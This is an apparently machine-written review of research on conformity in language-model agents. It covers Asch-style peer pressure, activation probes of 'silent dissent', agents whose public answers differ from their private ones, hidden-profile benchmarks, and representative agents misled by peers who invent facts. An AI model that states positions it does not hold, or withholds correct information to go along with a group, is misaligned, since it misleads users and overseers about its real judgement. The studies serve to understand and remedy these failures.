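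This is the best evidence so far that language models respond to social pressure itself. A named ballot affects approval but not accuracy. The nine-model study of diagnoses and verdicts varied nothing of that kind, though it called its results "normative-like". The effect also appeared with three different sentences, so it is less likely to be due to one odd phrase.

It is less clear why the models agreed with their peers. The prompt asks the model to play a person with colleagues and a performance review, and a good impression would include some caution about standing out. The model could also be working out what the prompt's author wants, since there is little reason to mention a performance review unless it is supposed to matter. And if the review does depend on the vote, agreeing is the better choice for an agent that cares about the review, much like choosing A when a game rewards agreement.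 Bito and colleagues also compared the model's internal activations under social pressure and under informational influence, which bears on whether the two also differ internally.

The 120 repetitions in each condition also add little evidence beyond the two basic prompts, one for each preferred fruit. Five of the six models ran at a temperature of 0 or 0.1, and at those settings a model gives nearly the same reply to the same prompt every time.

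Most importantly, the model had nothing to lose by changing its vote. It had no private information, only a preference for a fruit that the prompt had assigned to it a few lines earlier. The experiment can't show that a named ballot would make a model abandon a correct answer that it would give on a secret one. Having the model vote on quiz questions by both secret and named ballot would test this directly. If it gave more wrong answers when its colleagues could see them, normative influence would be making it less accurate.

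### Plausible and implausible answers

Almost all of the models discussed so far are old, and many are small. In October 2026, *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, 2026) tested six much stronger ones: GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Argon. It asked a few questions hundreds of times, rather than many questions once, and measured how the answers shifted.

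Each model filled the gap in ten sentences, 100 times per sentence. One sentence was about the feeling Anna couldn't shake when she saw trigonometry problems on her exam. The model then chose between its most frequent word, an alternative and two fillers. The alternative was either a word the model had sometimes written or one it had never written. The never-written words were close in meaning to the most frequent word, somewhat similar or very different. The model chose again after seeing that one, two, five or ten other participants had all picked the alternative.

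When ten participants chose the same word, the model's share of choices for that word rose by 49 percentage points if the model sometimes wrote it on its own. The share rose by 30 points for a word close in meaning, by 24 points for a somewhat similar one, and not at all for a very different one. All six models followed this pattern. For example, GPT-6 Sol always chose "dread" over "anxiety" for Anna when it answered alone, but it chose "anxiety" in 96 of 100 trials after five participants had chosen it. It never chose "excitement", however many participants had.

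Rajasekaran and Vasileiou use "informational influence" and "normative influence" only as labels, the first for the shift towards words that a model already uses and the second for the shift towards words that it never wrote. The second label doesn't fit well. A word that never came up in 100 trials could still have a probability of up to about 3%, or odds of roughly 1 to 32. If the participants judged independently and were each right two times in three, like the urn players, each vote would double those odds, and five votes would raise the probability to about 50%. Switching to "anxiety" can therefore be a sensible use of evidence, and it was hardly a mistake, since both words suit the sentence.

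The models never chose "excitement", which fits this reading. The word makes the sentence absurd, so its initial probability is too low for ten votes to make it the models' answer. Asch's students sometimes went along with the group even when the lines were plainly different lengths. If a similar pressure to agree affected these models, they should have chosen the absurd word at least occasionally.

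The effect of group size is harder to explain. The shift grew up to five participants and then barely changed, although ten independent votes should count for more than five. GPT-6 Sol even chose "anxiety" less often with ten participants (68 trials) than with five. A model would behave this way if it treated the later answers as copies of the earlier ones, or if it treated a long list of identical answers as suspect.

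The small models in the speaker-free test switched to a random wrong option most of the time, but this doesn't show that stronger models have learned to resist implausible answers. The two tests differ in difficulty as well as model strength, because choosing a word for a simple sentence is much easier than answering a hard quiz question. The word-choice experiment also has no version without speakers, and a list of ten words with no participants might shift the answers just as far.

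### Recognition of Asch's experiment

Asch's experiment appears in many textbooks, so every large model's training data probably includes descriptions of it. A model that recognises the design might give in because it has learned that subjects are expected to. It would then be reproducing what it learned about the experiment, and its conformity would be weak evidence of how it behaves on real tasks.

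Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tested this with three open-weight models: Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B and gpt-oss-120B. Scripted peers all named the same wrong line before the model answered. Half of the prompts described the task as a replication of Asch's conformity experiment, and the other half presented it as routine. A second variation replaced the lines with invented strings of symbols to make the task look less like Asch's experiment.

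When the prompt didn't name the experiment, conformity was within one percentage point of zero for every model on both tasks. Naming it made no difference to either Llama model, but raised gpt-oss-120B's conformity from 0% to 83.3% with lines and to 39.2% with symbols. In its replies, the model sometimes gave the correct length and then explained that it was following the group.

These results support half of the objection. At least one model can produce Asch's effect on request, so an experiment that names Asch in its prompt measures very little. Bose notes that the name may also work as an instruction, because "conformity experiment" indicates what kind of behaviour is of interest. Bose has not yet tried naming the wrong experiment in the prompt, which would help to separate this effect from the model's knowledge of Asch's result.

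The other half of the objection, that models gave in because they recognised the design on their own, is poorly supported. If it were true, the line task should have produced conformity even without the name, since it is the most famous version, but it produced none in 360 trials. Larger models, which have more knowledge of psychology, should also conform more, but in *LLMs Trust Their Own* they conformed less. The evidence from larger models is weaker, because a model that recognises the trick may just as well resist it. A low rate on the line task could then also come from recognition, and would not guarantee independence on unfamiliar problems.

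Models can also conform without being told the name of the experiment. *Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents* (2026) showed AI agents images of lines, colours and dots, and varied the size and unanimity of the group. The agents' patterns of conformity were very similar to those in people. Reading a length from an image is harder for a model than comparing two numbers, so peers' answers may have been more useful to these agents than to Bose's.

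Recognition of Asch's experiment is an even less likely explanation for the other results. The speaker-free lines contain no group, so a model has no social experiment to recognise. A model acting out Asch's script should also go along with an obviously wrong answer, since that behaviour made the experiment famous. The strongest models instead followed the group when choosing between two reasonable words and ignored it when its choice was absurd.

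## What an agent still represents after it gives in

A conformity rate measures how often agents change their answers, but an agent can change its answer without changing its mind. Psychologists call it private acceptance when a person comes to agree with the group, and public compliance when the person only goes along with it. Informational influence should lead to private acceptance, while normative influence requires only public compliance.

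In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (October 2026) looked for signs of an agent's own answer in the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. A coordinator told agents which letter to give on a multiple-choice question, whatever they thought, and the researchers first searched the activations for the agent's own letter. That letter did not rank first in any of 1,000 cases, even though the researchers knew that the agent's own answer differed from the coordinator's. They then searched for a fact that the agent needs to work out its answer.

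### A country that nobody mentions

The question "What is the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located?" takes two steps to answer, from the landmark to Spain and from Spain to Madrid, so researchers call it a two-hop question. An agent might first answer Madrid, then see three scripted peers all answer Rome. Nobody has written "Spain", so if the agent still represents Spain as it begins to answer "Rome", it can't be copying the word from the conversation. "Madrid" would be a worse marker because the agent's own earlier answer contains it.

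Ni and Zou tested four open-weight models: Qwen3.5-4B, Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma 4 E4B and Llama 3.1 8B. They used only questions for which the model knew both steps, between 3% and 9% of a large collection, and continued with a question only if the agent first answered it correctly alone. Three of the four models never gave in on questions about capitals, like the Sagrada Familia example, so their cases of giving in all come from other questions. Some of these asked for the country of a person's birth city, with the city as the unstated premise.

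To find the premise, the researchers used the Jacobian lens, which Anthropic introduced in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. At each point in a text, a model holds a long list of numbers, which its layers update one after another. The last layer's list determines the next word. The lens estimates which words an earlier list is likely to make the model produce, now or later:

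word scores = *U* × norm(*J* × *h*).

Here *h* is the list at some layer, and *J* describes how small changes to that list affect the final list, averaged over many unrelated texts. "Norm" rescales the result, and *U* is the model's table for turning the final list into word scores. Averaging picks out the words the model could produce in general, rather than those it produces in one context. An older method, the logit lens, leaves out *J* and treats every layer as if it were the last, which works poorly in earlier layers.

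In Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), researchers asked Claude how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The lens showed "spider" before Claude answered 8, and when the researchers replaced the "spider" pattern with the "ant" pattern, Claude answered 6. So a model can use an unstated premise that the lens detects. But the lens is incomplete, and in its basic form it finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, which is a word or piece of a word in the model's vocabulary.

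### How much of the premise remains

Ni and Zou's score is the share of selected layers in which the original premise ranks among the top 100 tokens, minus the same share for an unrelated premise. This is a demanding standard because the vocabularies contain between 128,000 and 262,000 tokens. The score is 1 if the original premise ranks in the top 100 in every selected layer and the unrelated one in none, and 0 if both rank there equally often.

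| Model | Gave in to three peers | Score when the agent gave in | Score when the peers agreed with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 25% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90% | 0.03 | 0.52 |

In the first three models, agents often still represented the original premise while giving the peers' answer. The logit lens scored at most 0.06 for the same agents. On the same questions, giving in lowered the score in every model. Qwen3.5-4B's score seems to rise when it gives in because only 54 agents did so, on questions where the premise was already easy to read.

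The models that gave in more often had lower scores when they did so, but this doesn't show that a weaker premise makes a model give in, because the order changes when each score is divided by the model's score with agreeing peers. Qwen3.6-27B kept 45% of that score and Gemma only 35%, although Gemma gave in less often. The researchers also selected the layers differently for different models, so small differences between the scores are not informative. Even Llama's score depends on the cutoff. It rises from 0.03 to 0.21 if the top 500 tokens count, so the premise was still present but weaker.

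Agents that gave in also represented the premise behind the peers' answer, with scores of 0.40, 0.16 and 0.21 in the first three models. This does not show that they had worked out the peers' reasoning. Outside the questions about capitals, the peers' answer fits many premises, so the model may just associate the answer with this premise.

### Hiding the agent's earlier answer

The agent's earlier answer, such as "Madrid", was still in the prompt when it answered again, so the model could have inferred Spain from it. To test this, Ni and Zou replaced the earlier answer with a note that an answer had been submitted. In another version, the agent gave its first answer only after hearing from its peers.

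| Model | Gave in, earlier answer visible | Gave in, earlier answer hidden | Gave in, no earlier answer | Score, hidden | Score, no earlier answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 89% | 62% | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 73% | 77% | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 25% | 36% | 43% | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90% | 71% | 60% | 0.25 | 0.39 |

All four models still represented the premise, so they could compute it from the question alone. The visible answer contributed to Qwen3.5-4B's score, which fell by 0.44 on the same questions when the researchers hid the answer. In Llama, hiding the answer raised the score by 0.23.

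Qwen3.5-4B looked highly independent when it could see its earlier answer but gave in almost every time when it could not. Its knowledge was the same in both cases, so most of its resistance came from seeing that answer. Deutsch and Gerard's subjects were also more independent when they signed their answers, although a signature creates an obligation that a line in a prompt may not.

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern with questions about the latitudes of cities. Gemma 3 12B changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see its first choice and 32.5% when it could not. With the choice visible and no advice from another model, it never changed its answer.

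Besides consistency, another possible explanation is that a visible "Madrid" adds a correct answer to a prompt that otherwise contains only wrong ones, and models often follow answers in their prompts whoever gave them. The best evidence that ownership matters comes from another October 2026 study, by Batra, Thukral and colleagues. *Who Convinced Whom?* swapped the labels on an agent's own response and a peer's response without changing the text. Labelling a response as the agent's own multiplied the odds of its answer by about 2.1 in Qwen3.5-9B, 3.0 in Llama 3.1 8B and 3.7 in Gemma 4 E4B. Moving the response elsewhere in the prompt had almost no effect. A model may trust its own text more, or it may have learned to continue a speaker's earlier position, and either would look like commitment.

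In Ni and Zou's experiment, only Llama gave in more often when it could see its earlier answer. The prompt format may explain this. The other models continued a plain transcript, while Llama received its peers' answers in a user message directly after its own reply, and that message could look like a correction. This explanation would fit the high rates of giving in reported in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, where the wrong answers also followed the model's own answer in the same conversation.

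A model's earlier answer can also push its later answers the other way. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) placed a "yes" or "no" in a model's previous turn and measured how it affected the answer to a different question. Pushing the model's activations along the direction associated with the first answer moved the second answer the opposite way on 96% of questions in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, but on at most 21% in three base models, which had not been trained to follow instructions. A model's own earlier words can therefore be a strong source of resistance, but not in every model or format.

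### Why a premise is not a belief

Ni and Zou call an agent that gives in but still represents its premise a "silent dissenter", though they say the dissent is in the representation and need not be a belief. This caution is necessary because a person can still think of the premise without secretly disagreeing with the group. Someone who hears three people say "Rome" might decide that they must know something about the question that he has missed, but he would still think of Spain when he read "Sagrada Familia". The same could be true of the models, since they can compute the premise from the question alone.

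A low score is even harder to interpret. When a coordinator ordered agents to state a particular answer, without giving them any reason to think it was correct, nearly all of them obeyed. Their scores fell to 0.25 in Qwen3.5-4B and at most 0.04 in the other models. An agent may skip the two steps when it already has to give a particular answer, so Llama's 0.03 does not show that its peers had persuaded it.

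To test whether agents that had given in could still use the premise, the researchers added its pattern to the agents' activations. This restored the original answer in 41% of cases in Qwen3.5-4B and 19% in Qwen3.6-27B, compared with 8% and 9% for an unrelated premise. It had no effect in Gemma or Llama. The method does not explain that lack of effect, because adding the pattern for the original answer worked in at least 66% of cases in every model. The result for the larger Qwen model is uncertain because the researchers chose the best strength for the added pattern after seeing the results, and the error ranges for the two premises meet.

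The smaller Qwen model therefore plausibly complies in public without accepting the answer in private. This conclusion is more tentative for the larger Qwen model and unproven for the other two models. Using the lens also does not yet improve a group's answers. When three copies of a model debated freely, a vote based on the answers in their activations was slightly less accurate than a vote on their stated answers after the first round of discussion (71% against 76% in Qwen3.5-4B, for example).

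### A forced answer and a peer's argument

In Ni and Zou's study, the peers gave only answers, but agents in a debate usually give reasons as well. Batra and colleagues asked when those reasons affect the decision. Three copies of a model answered 2,400 questions about facts, values and safety, then read each other's responses and answered again. In a control condition called reflection, the agents reconsidered the same questions without seeing their peers' responses.

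The researchers reran the cases in which an agent changed its answer, stopping after it had read its peers' messages but before it had written any reasons. They then forced it to answer. If the forced answer matches the one the agent gave in the original run, the reasons it wrote in that run probably did not change its mind.

| Model | Forced answer matched the later one, debate | Forced answer matched the later one, reflection |
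|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65.4% | 22.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.4% | 35.4% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 48.5% | 12.6% |

In about half or more of the cases where an agent changed its answer, it had apparently settled on the new answer before it began to explain it. A reader of the debate would see a careful argument followed by a conclusion, even though the agent may have reached the conclusion first.

One control makes the gap between debate and reflection harder to interpret. When the researchers inserted reasoning about an unrelated question before forcing Qwen's answer, the gap shrank from 43 points to about 5, mostly because the match rate under reflection rose to 48.0%. The rate in debate fell only to 52.6%. Without reasoning, an agent alone may repeat its last answer. Any text that makes it less likely to do so will produce more matches, especially on questions with two options, where an agent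 that drops its old answer must choose the new one. The debate figures are good evidence of early decisions, but the reflection figures probably understate how early agents decide when they are alone.

Agents do respond to a peer's reasons. Batra and colleagues removed either the peer's final answer or its reasoning and measured how far the remaining part moved the agent from its old answer towards the peer's. In Qwen, the answer alone raised the log odds of the peer's answer by 0.59, and the reasoning alone raised them by 1.31. For an agent evenly split between the two answers, these shifts would raise the probability of the peer's answer from 50% to 64% and 79%, respectively. Reasoning accounted for 69% of the combined effect in Qwen and 60% in Gemma.

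These shares may overstate the effect of arguments. The version without an answer removed only the line stating the answer, and an argument for option B usually still shows that its author favours B. Replacing the argument with a bad one for the same option would show how much the quality of the argument matters.

The agents' responses also depended on who was speaking. A peer's described track record, strong or poor, influenced all three models more than whether it was described as a professor or a member of the public. A professor with a poor record had less influence than a peer with no description. This supports the earlier suggestion that models use labels partly as evidence of reliability.

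Whatever moves the individual agents, their agreement becomes weaker evidence. If *ρ* is the correlation between the agents' being right, three agents are worth

3 / (1 + 2*ρ*)

independent voters. On questions where the agents had first disagreed, this fell to between 1.02 and 1.07 after twelve rounds of debate, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 under reflection. By then, three agreeing agents were worth little more than one.

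### Asking agents in private

Asking an agent for an answer the others won't see separates compliance from acceptance more directly. *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah and colleagues, 2026) did this with ten models in debates about a promotion, a political bill and a manuscript. When agreeing with a partner would help the agent's career or relationships, its public position differed from its confidential one in roughly 40% of turns, compared with about 3% without that pressure. The rate was about 9% for Claude Opus 4.6 and over 90% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, both since replaced. The agents were playing roles with a built-in conflict of interest, so a private objection may just have been part of the role.

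*Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* is weaker evidence of hidden disagreement. Its prompts assigned the agents' private opposition, and the agents gave their private views only before the discussion, so they may no longer have been opposed afterward. *Phantom Consensus* (2026) avoids assigned views by having agents judge alone first. Across its nine models, ambiguous public signals could lead agents to abandon reliable private judgments and converge on a choice that the group did not privately support.

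*Believed but Not Said* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) found the reverse of compliance, with agents giving a false answer more often in private than in public. The study tested Hy3-preview, Qwen3.5-Flash, Mistral Small 3.2, Gemma 4 26B, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and gpt-oss-120B. Groups of ten agents discussed a factual question while three of them kept asserting the same false answer. The other agents gave that answer in private after 51.6% of their turns but endorsed it publicly in only 19.7%. The private question asked agents to draw on the discussion, so they might only have been summarising it. But when the researchers asked for the agent's own answer instead, 86.4% of the false answers remained.

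Deutsch and Gerard's distinction would roughly predict the difference between these results. Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues gave agents a social reason to agree in public and no new evidence, while Huang and colleagues' agents heard repeated claims about a fact and had nothing to gain by agreeing. Since the studies also used different models, topics and prompts, this explanation needs to be tested within one experiment. Private answers are also responses to a prompt, and the agents in the factual discussion could see the last five rounds when they gave theirs. Repeated text can change a model's answer even when there are no speakers.

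Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, found that reasoning models hid their disagreement less often than other models did. But when reasoning models did state the majority's answer, their private answer was more likely to have changed to match.

An agent that privately keeps the right answer may still not help its group. In the discussions Huang and colleagues studied, agents that still gave the true answer in private publicly rejected the false one in only 61.9% of their turns. In most of the other turns, they hedged or left the false answer unchallenged, so the other agents heard nothing that might have corrected them.

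## Group discussions in which each agent holds a private clue

An agent's silence hurts a group more when no other agent has its information. In 1985, the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus designed an experiment to study this problem in people. In this hidden-profile task, the facts that every member knows favour a wrong option, and members can find the right one only by combining their private clues.

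Suppose three agents have to choose an office for their firm, and every advantage counts for one point.

| Advantage | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office A has the lowest rent | knows | knows | knows |
| Office A is next to the station | knows | knows | knows |
| Office B has parking | knows | knows | knows |
| Office C has the fastest internet | knows | | |
| Office C has a flexible lease | | knows | |
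| Office C has room for new staff | | | knows |
| Points the agent sees for A, B and C | 2, 1, 1 | 2, 1, 1 | 2, 1, 1 |

Each agent sees two points for A and votes for A. But together the agents know of three points for C, so the group should choose C. If even one agent doesn't share its clue, C only ties with A.

Each agent followed its own evidence rather than deferring to the others. The vote is still misleading, because it counts the same two facts about A three times and leaves out every private clue. In the urn game, a player's early guess revealed their draw, but these agents would vote for A with or without their clues, so they can learn each other's clues only if they state them.

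Exchanging probabilities instead of votes doesn't always help either. Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, give the example of one agent that knows which of two connectors a customer ordered and another that knows which one arrived. Each correctly puts the chance of a match at 50%, whatever it knows, so the two estimates are useless together. The two connector types would settle the question. Chu and Shen measure what such reports leave out:

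reporting loss = lowest expected error given the reports − lowest expected error given the evidence itself.

The loss is zero for independent evidence, such as the urn draws, but total for the connector estimates. In a longer matching task, combining the probabilities reported by Qwen3.5-9B, Qwen3.5-27B or Gemma 4 E4B gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases. The same models got all 60 right when they could read the specifications.

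### HiddenBench and its 65 tasks

Li, Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, turned the hidden-profile task into a benchmark for language models, called HiddenBench. If *S* stands for the shared facts and *U*ᵢ for agent *i*'s private clues, their formal condition has two parts:

- the choice based on *S* and *U*ᵢ is wrong for at least one agent *i*;
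- the choice based on *S* and all the agents' clues together is right.

This is a weak requirement, because the other agents could know the answer from the start. Li and colleagues used a stricter test to choose tasks for the benchmark. They had GPT-4.1 write 200 candidate tasks and then try each one without any discussion. They kept a task only if GPT-4.1 chose correctly at least 80% of the time when given every fact, and at most 20% of the time when given only the shared facts and one agent's clues. That left 57 tasks, and they added three of their own and five from experiments with people.

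In one task, four agents play village leaders choosing an evacuation route. One knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and another knows that a fire has blocked the truck. Neither clue alone rules out the tunnel, so an agent holding one of them may see no reason to mention it. The agents aren't told in the prompt that the others know different things, and they are asked to keep each message to one or two sentences.

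Li and colleagues tested 15 models from the GPT, Gemini, Qwen and Llama families, including GPT-4.1, several versions of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have since replaced these. The researchers also ran three of the tasks with 96 people, who chatted in groups of four for 15 minutes.

| Who decided | Before discussion | After discussion | With every fact, no discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
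| People, three tasks | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1, same three tasks | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 65 tasks | 21.7% | 67.1% | 98.1% |
| Average of 15 models, 65 tasks | between 8% and 22% | 30.1% | 80.7% |

Nearly all the tasks have three options, so random guessing would score about 33%. The average group scored slightly below that after its discussion. Models that did well on the tasks alone did not always do well in a group. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning scored 75 points lower in a group than it did alone with every fact, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 31 points lower. Larger groups did worse. With GPT-4.1, discussion added 35 points in groups of three but less than one point in groups of seven, although only five tasks had seven agents.

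People failed too, but less badly than GPT-4.1. Discussion closed a little over half of the gap between how people performed with only their own clues and how they performed with all the clues, compared with just under a third for GPT-4.1. The comparison is rough because it covers only three tasks and one model, and it doesn't show that people would beat Gemini 2.5 Pro.

HiddenBench is also limited as a test of judgement because its private clues point to the correct answer. In *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* (Imel, Charradi and colleagues, 2026), Qwen2.5 7B chose correctly 91% of the time when given only the private clues, about 70% when given every fact, and 6% when given only the shared facts. An agent that blindly trusted any fact mentioned by only one member would therefore do very well. Imel and colleagues built another set of tasks, CrossProfile, in which the private facts are sometimes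 misleading. On these tasks, keeping the rarest facts worked no better on average than keeping facts at random (64.0% against 64.5% for Qwen2.5 7B).

### Where the clues get lost

A private clue can fail to help the group because its holder doesn't share it, because the others hear it but give it too little weight, or because its holder drops it once the others agree with each other. The evidence is strongest for the first cause.

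Imel and colleagues let Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash discuss the HiddenBench tasks freely for two rounds. The groups' final votes were right 24% to 32% of the time, although the same models scored 62% to 90% when they had every fact. Private facts appeared in full in at most 2.4% of cases (1.7% for DeepSeek). These figures are surely too low, because the search relied on matching text and could miss paraphrased clues. But paraphrases can't have been very common or useful, because a model that read the whole transcript before deciding scored 22% to 34%, slightly worse than one that read none of it (34% to 37%).

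Li and colleagues tested the same explanation by making every agent state everything it knew in its first message. On 18 tasks, accuracy rose from 3.7% to 92.6% for GPT-4.1 and from 17.3% to 98.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The typical gain would probably be smaller, because these models started much higher on the full benchmark, at about 34% and 55%. Still, the final scores leave little doubt that both models could use the clues once they had them.

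Agents also choose which clues to state. In a hiring task by Mansuri and colleagues, each agent could reveal one finding per round about either of two candidates. Reasoning models mostly revealed findings that supported their own current choice, which was usually wrong. GPT-4o-mini revealed enough evidence more often and, although it was worse at using that evidence, gained more from discussion than the stronger models did.

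Whether groups discount clues they have heard depends on the kind of evidence. A HiddenBench clue often helps rule out an option, so it is hard to ignore. CrossProfile is more like the office example, because each task has five facts supporting the right option and three supporting a rival. Imel and colleagues gave a model all the facts as a list of notes, each tagged with the agents who had stated it. When the facts for the right option were private and those for the rival were shared, accuracy was 54% for Qwen2.5 7B, 56% for Llama 3.1 8B and 73% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Without the tags, accuracy rose to 69%, 69% and 97%, respectively.

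The models evidently gave a fact more weight when four agents had stated it, even though all four had received it at the start and had not checked it independently. This extra weight isn't always harmful. When the widely known facts supported the right option, removing the tags lowered Qwen's accuracy by 11 points.

It is much harder to say how often an agent drops a clue because the others agree. Li and colleagues quote agents in weak groups saying "I agree—let's choose East Town" before the private clues have come out, but they don't count such cases. Mansuri and colleagues come closer by tracking answers instead of clues. In their model, an agent that disagrees with the majority states the majority's answer anyway with probability *c*, and then also adopts it in private with probability *a*. The net correction rate *γ* is how much more readily agents facing disagreement switch from wrong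 to right than from right to wrong. When almost everyone is wrong, the few who are right gain ground only if (1 − *c*)*γ* is greater than *ca*. Discussion can therefore rescue the group only if *c* is below

*c*\* = *γ* / (*γ* + *a*).

For example, the limit is 0.55 when *γ* = 0.6 and *a* = 0.5. It falls to 0.375 if agents adopt every answer they state (*a* = 1).

To test this, the researchers replaced the agents' public answers with the majority's, which removed nearly all the benefit of discussion. When they published the private answers instead, only GPT-4o-mini improved. The private and public answers of GPT-5.6 Luna, Ling-3.0 Flash and Gemini 3.8 Flash already matched. In most rounds where a reasoning model switched to the majority's answer, the shared findings also favoured that answer, and the model's private answer had changed too. These agents may have been weighing the visible evidence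 correctly, but that evidence was a biased selection, so the third kind of failure was partly a result of the first.

### Getting the clues into the open

Li and colleagues tried several remedies, with mixed results.

| Remedy | Model and tasks | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell agents that they hold different facts | GPT-4.1, 3 tasks | 23% | 37% |
| Tell agents to share everything | GPT-4.1, 3 tasks | 23% | 47% |
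| Make one agent in four argue against the others | GPT-4.1, 3 tasks | 23% | 49% |
| Make one agent in four argue against the others | Gemini 2.5 Flash, 3 tasks | 89% | 31% |
| Exchange facts, then decide | GPT-4.1, 18 tasks | 4% | 80% |
| Exchange facts, then decide | Gemini 2.5 Flash, 18 tasks | 17% | 73% |

In the last remedy, each agent spends two rounds stating one or two relevant facts and a reason why the leading option might be wrong, then sums up the strongest evidence and votes. The improvements are again measured from the low baselines, but this simple procedure worked for all three models tested with it. Adding a dissenter is riskier because it helped GPT-4.1 but made Gemini 2.5 Flash's discussions, which had been going well, much worse.

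Asking for evidence before recommendations doesn't work for every model. Imel and colleagues found that it raised accuracy by 25 to 31 points when Llama 3.1 8B read the transcript, but made no detectable difference for Qwen2.5 7B. Mansuri and colleagues got larger gains from discussion by telling agents to answer honestly even when everyone else disagreed. Turning reasoning off (or down to its lowest setting) also increased the gain in all six models they compared, because the agents were then less quick to adopt the majority's answer in private.

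Questions can help when an agent can't tell that a fact it holds matters. In one of Chu and Shen's tasks, one agent had an error code and the other had a manual with 16 or 64 entries. Their messages had to be very short. Both Qwen3.5 models answered 74 of 100 cases correctly when the agent with the manual sent what it could without knowing the code, and all 100 when the other agent first sent it the code. Gemma 4 E4B often left the code out of its question, so asking didn't improve its results. Asking was unnecessary when a compact format let the whole manual fit into one message.

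In *Consilience*, Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026) built a more elaborate remedy, a program that decides after each message who should speak next and what to ask for. First, every agent reports a probability for each option. From these reports and the transcript, the program assesses how uncertain the group is, how much its members disagree, how much the last message repeated earlier ones or added something new, how long the discussion has become, and whether the group has grown confident too early. It combines these measures into a single score, where lower is better.

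The program then chooses one of four requests. It can ask the agent whose beliefs are furthest from the group's average to challenge the leading answer or explain a disagreement. Or it can ask the agent that has spoken least for an unshared fact or its most telling evidence.

Before carrying out the request, the program simulates the next turn for every available request and compares the resulting scores. The regret of a request is how much worse its score is than the best one. If the regret is above a threshold, the program switches to the best request. The threshold comes from earlier discussions through a method called conformal prediction, which guarantees that the first choice's regret will stay within the threshold with a chosen probability, such as 90%. This guarantee applies to one turn at a time and only to the program's own score, so the group's answer can still be wrong.

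On HiddenBench, a version of Consilience with simple fixed rules averaged 83% across 12 models ranging from Qwen3-0.6B to DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Groups that only took turns averaged 26%, and agents with every fact but no discussion averaged about 70%. The Consilience agents, whose clues were scattered among them, may have done better than agents with every fact because a model can overlook facts in a long prompt, and a discussion gives it several chances to notice them.

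The threshold contributes little to this result, since the same rules without it averaged 82% on the same 12 models. This is unsurprising because the program has to simulate every request to calculate regret, so it could pick the best one each time. The gain more likely comes from asking for clues. Accuracy fell most when Babu and colleagues removed the request to quiet members, and also fell substantially without the request for unshared facts. Both requests are hints that an agent may know something the others don't, which agents in HiddenBench normally have to work out themselves. On a second set of tasks, about group travel, the best version scored 67%, compared with 50% for taking turns.

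### One agent deciding for the group

In many systems, one agent collects the other members' opinions and gives the user a decision, instead of the members voting. Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, studied how misleading peers affect this representative agent. The representative saw a question and the answers of five peers, each with a short reason. The researchers instructed up to all five peers to argue for the same wrong answer. The questions covered social bias, academic subjects and the choice of software tools. The models were Qwen2.5 (7B and 14B), Gemma 3 12B, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, all now outdated.

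Most representatives coped with one or two misleading peers out of five, but their accuracy fell sharply when three were misleading. When all five were, Gemma 3 12B was right less than 10% of the time. The reasoning model o4-mini showed the same pattern. As in the quiz experiments with unanimous peers, no agent held a private clue, so the representative could have worked out the answer alone. But its prompt included instructions to choose "based on the responses generated by other agents" and to integrate their views into one conclusion. Siding with three of five peers is a reasonable way to follow those instructions, so the drop in accuracy is weak evidence of social pressure.

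Ko and colleagues varied the peers' expertise by changing the model that wrote their arguments, without giving any peer a title. Three misleading peers running Qwen2.5 14B misled the representative more than three running the 7B version. In one example, a Qwen2.5 7B representative followed one incorrect 14B peer over four correct peers. Capability wasn't the only factor, since Qwen2.5 14B sometimes misled Qwen representatives more than GPT-4o did. Models may be more easily persuaded by arguments that resemble their own writing.

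Longer arguments were also more misleading. When a single misleading peer wrote three paragraphs instead of one sentence, Qwen2.5 7B lost 3 to 4 points on the bias questions. Qwen2.5 14B lost about 10 points on questions whose text contained the answer, but hardly any when the right answer was "unknown". Ko and colleagues attribute this to verbosity. However, the misleading peers were free to invent facts and sources, so a longer argument also contained more false evidence. Padding a one-sentence argument with irrelevant text would show whether length matters by itself.

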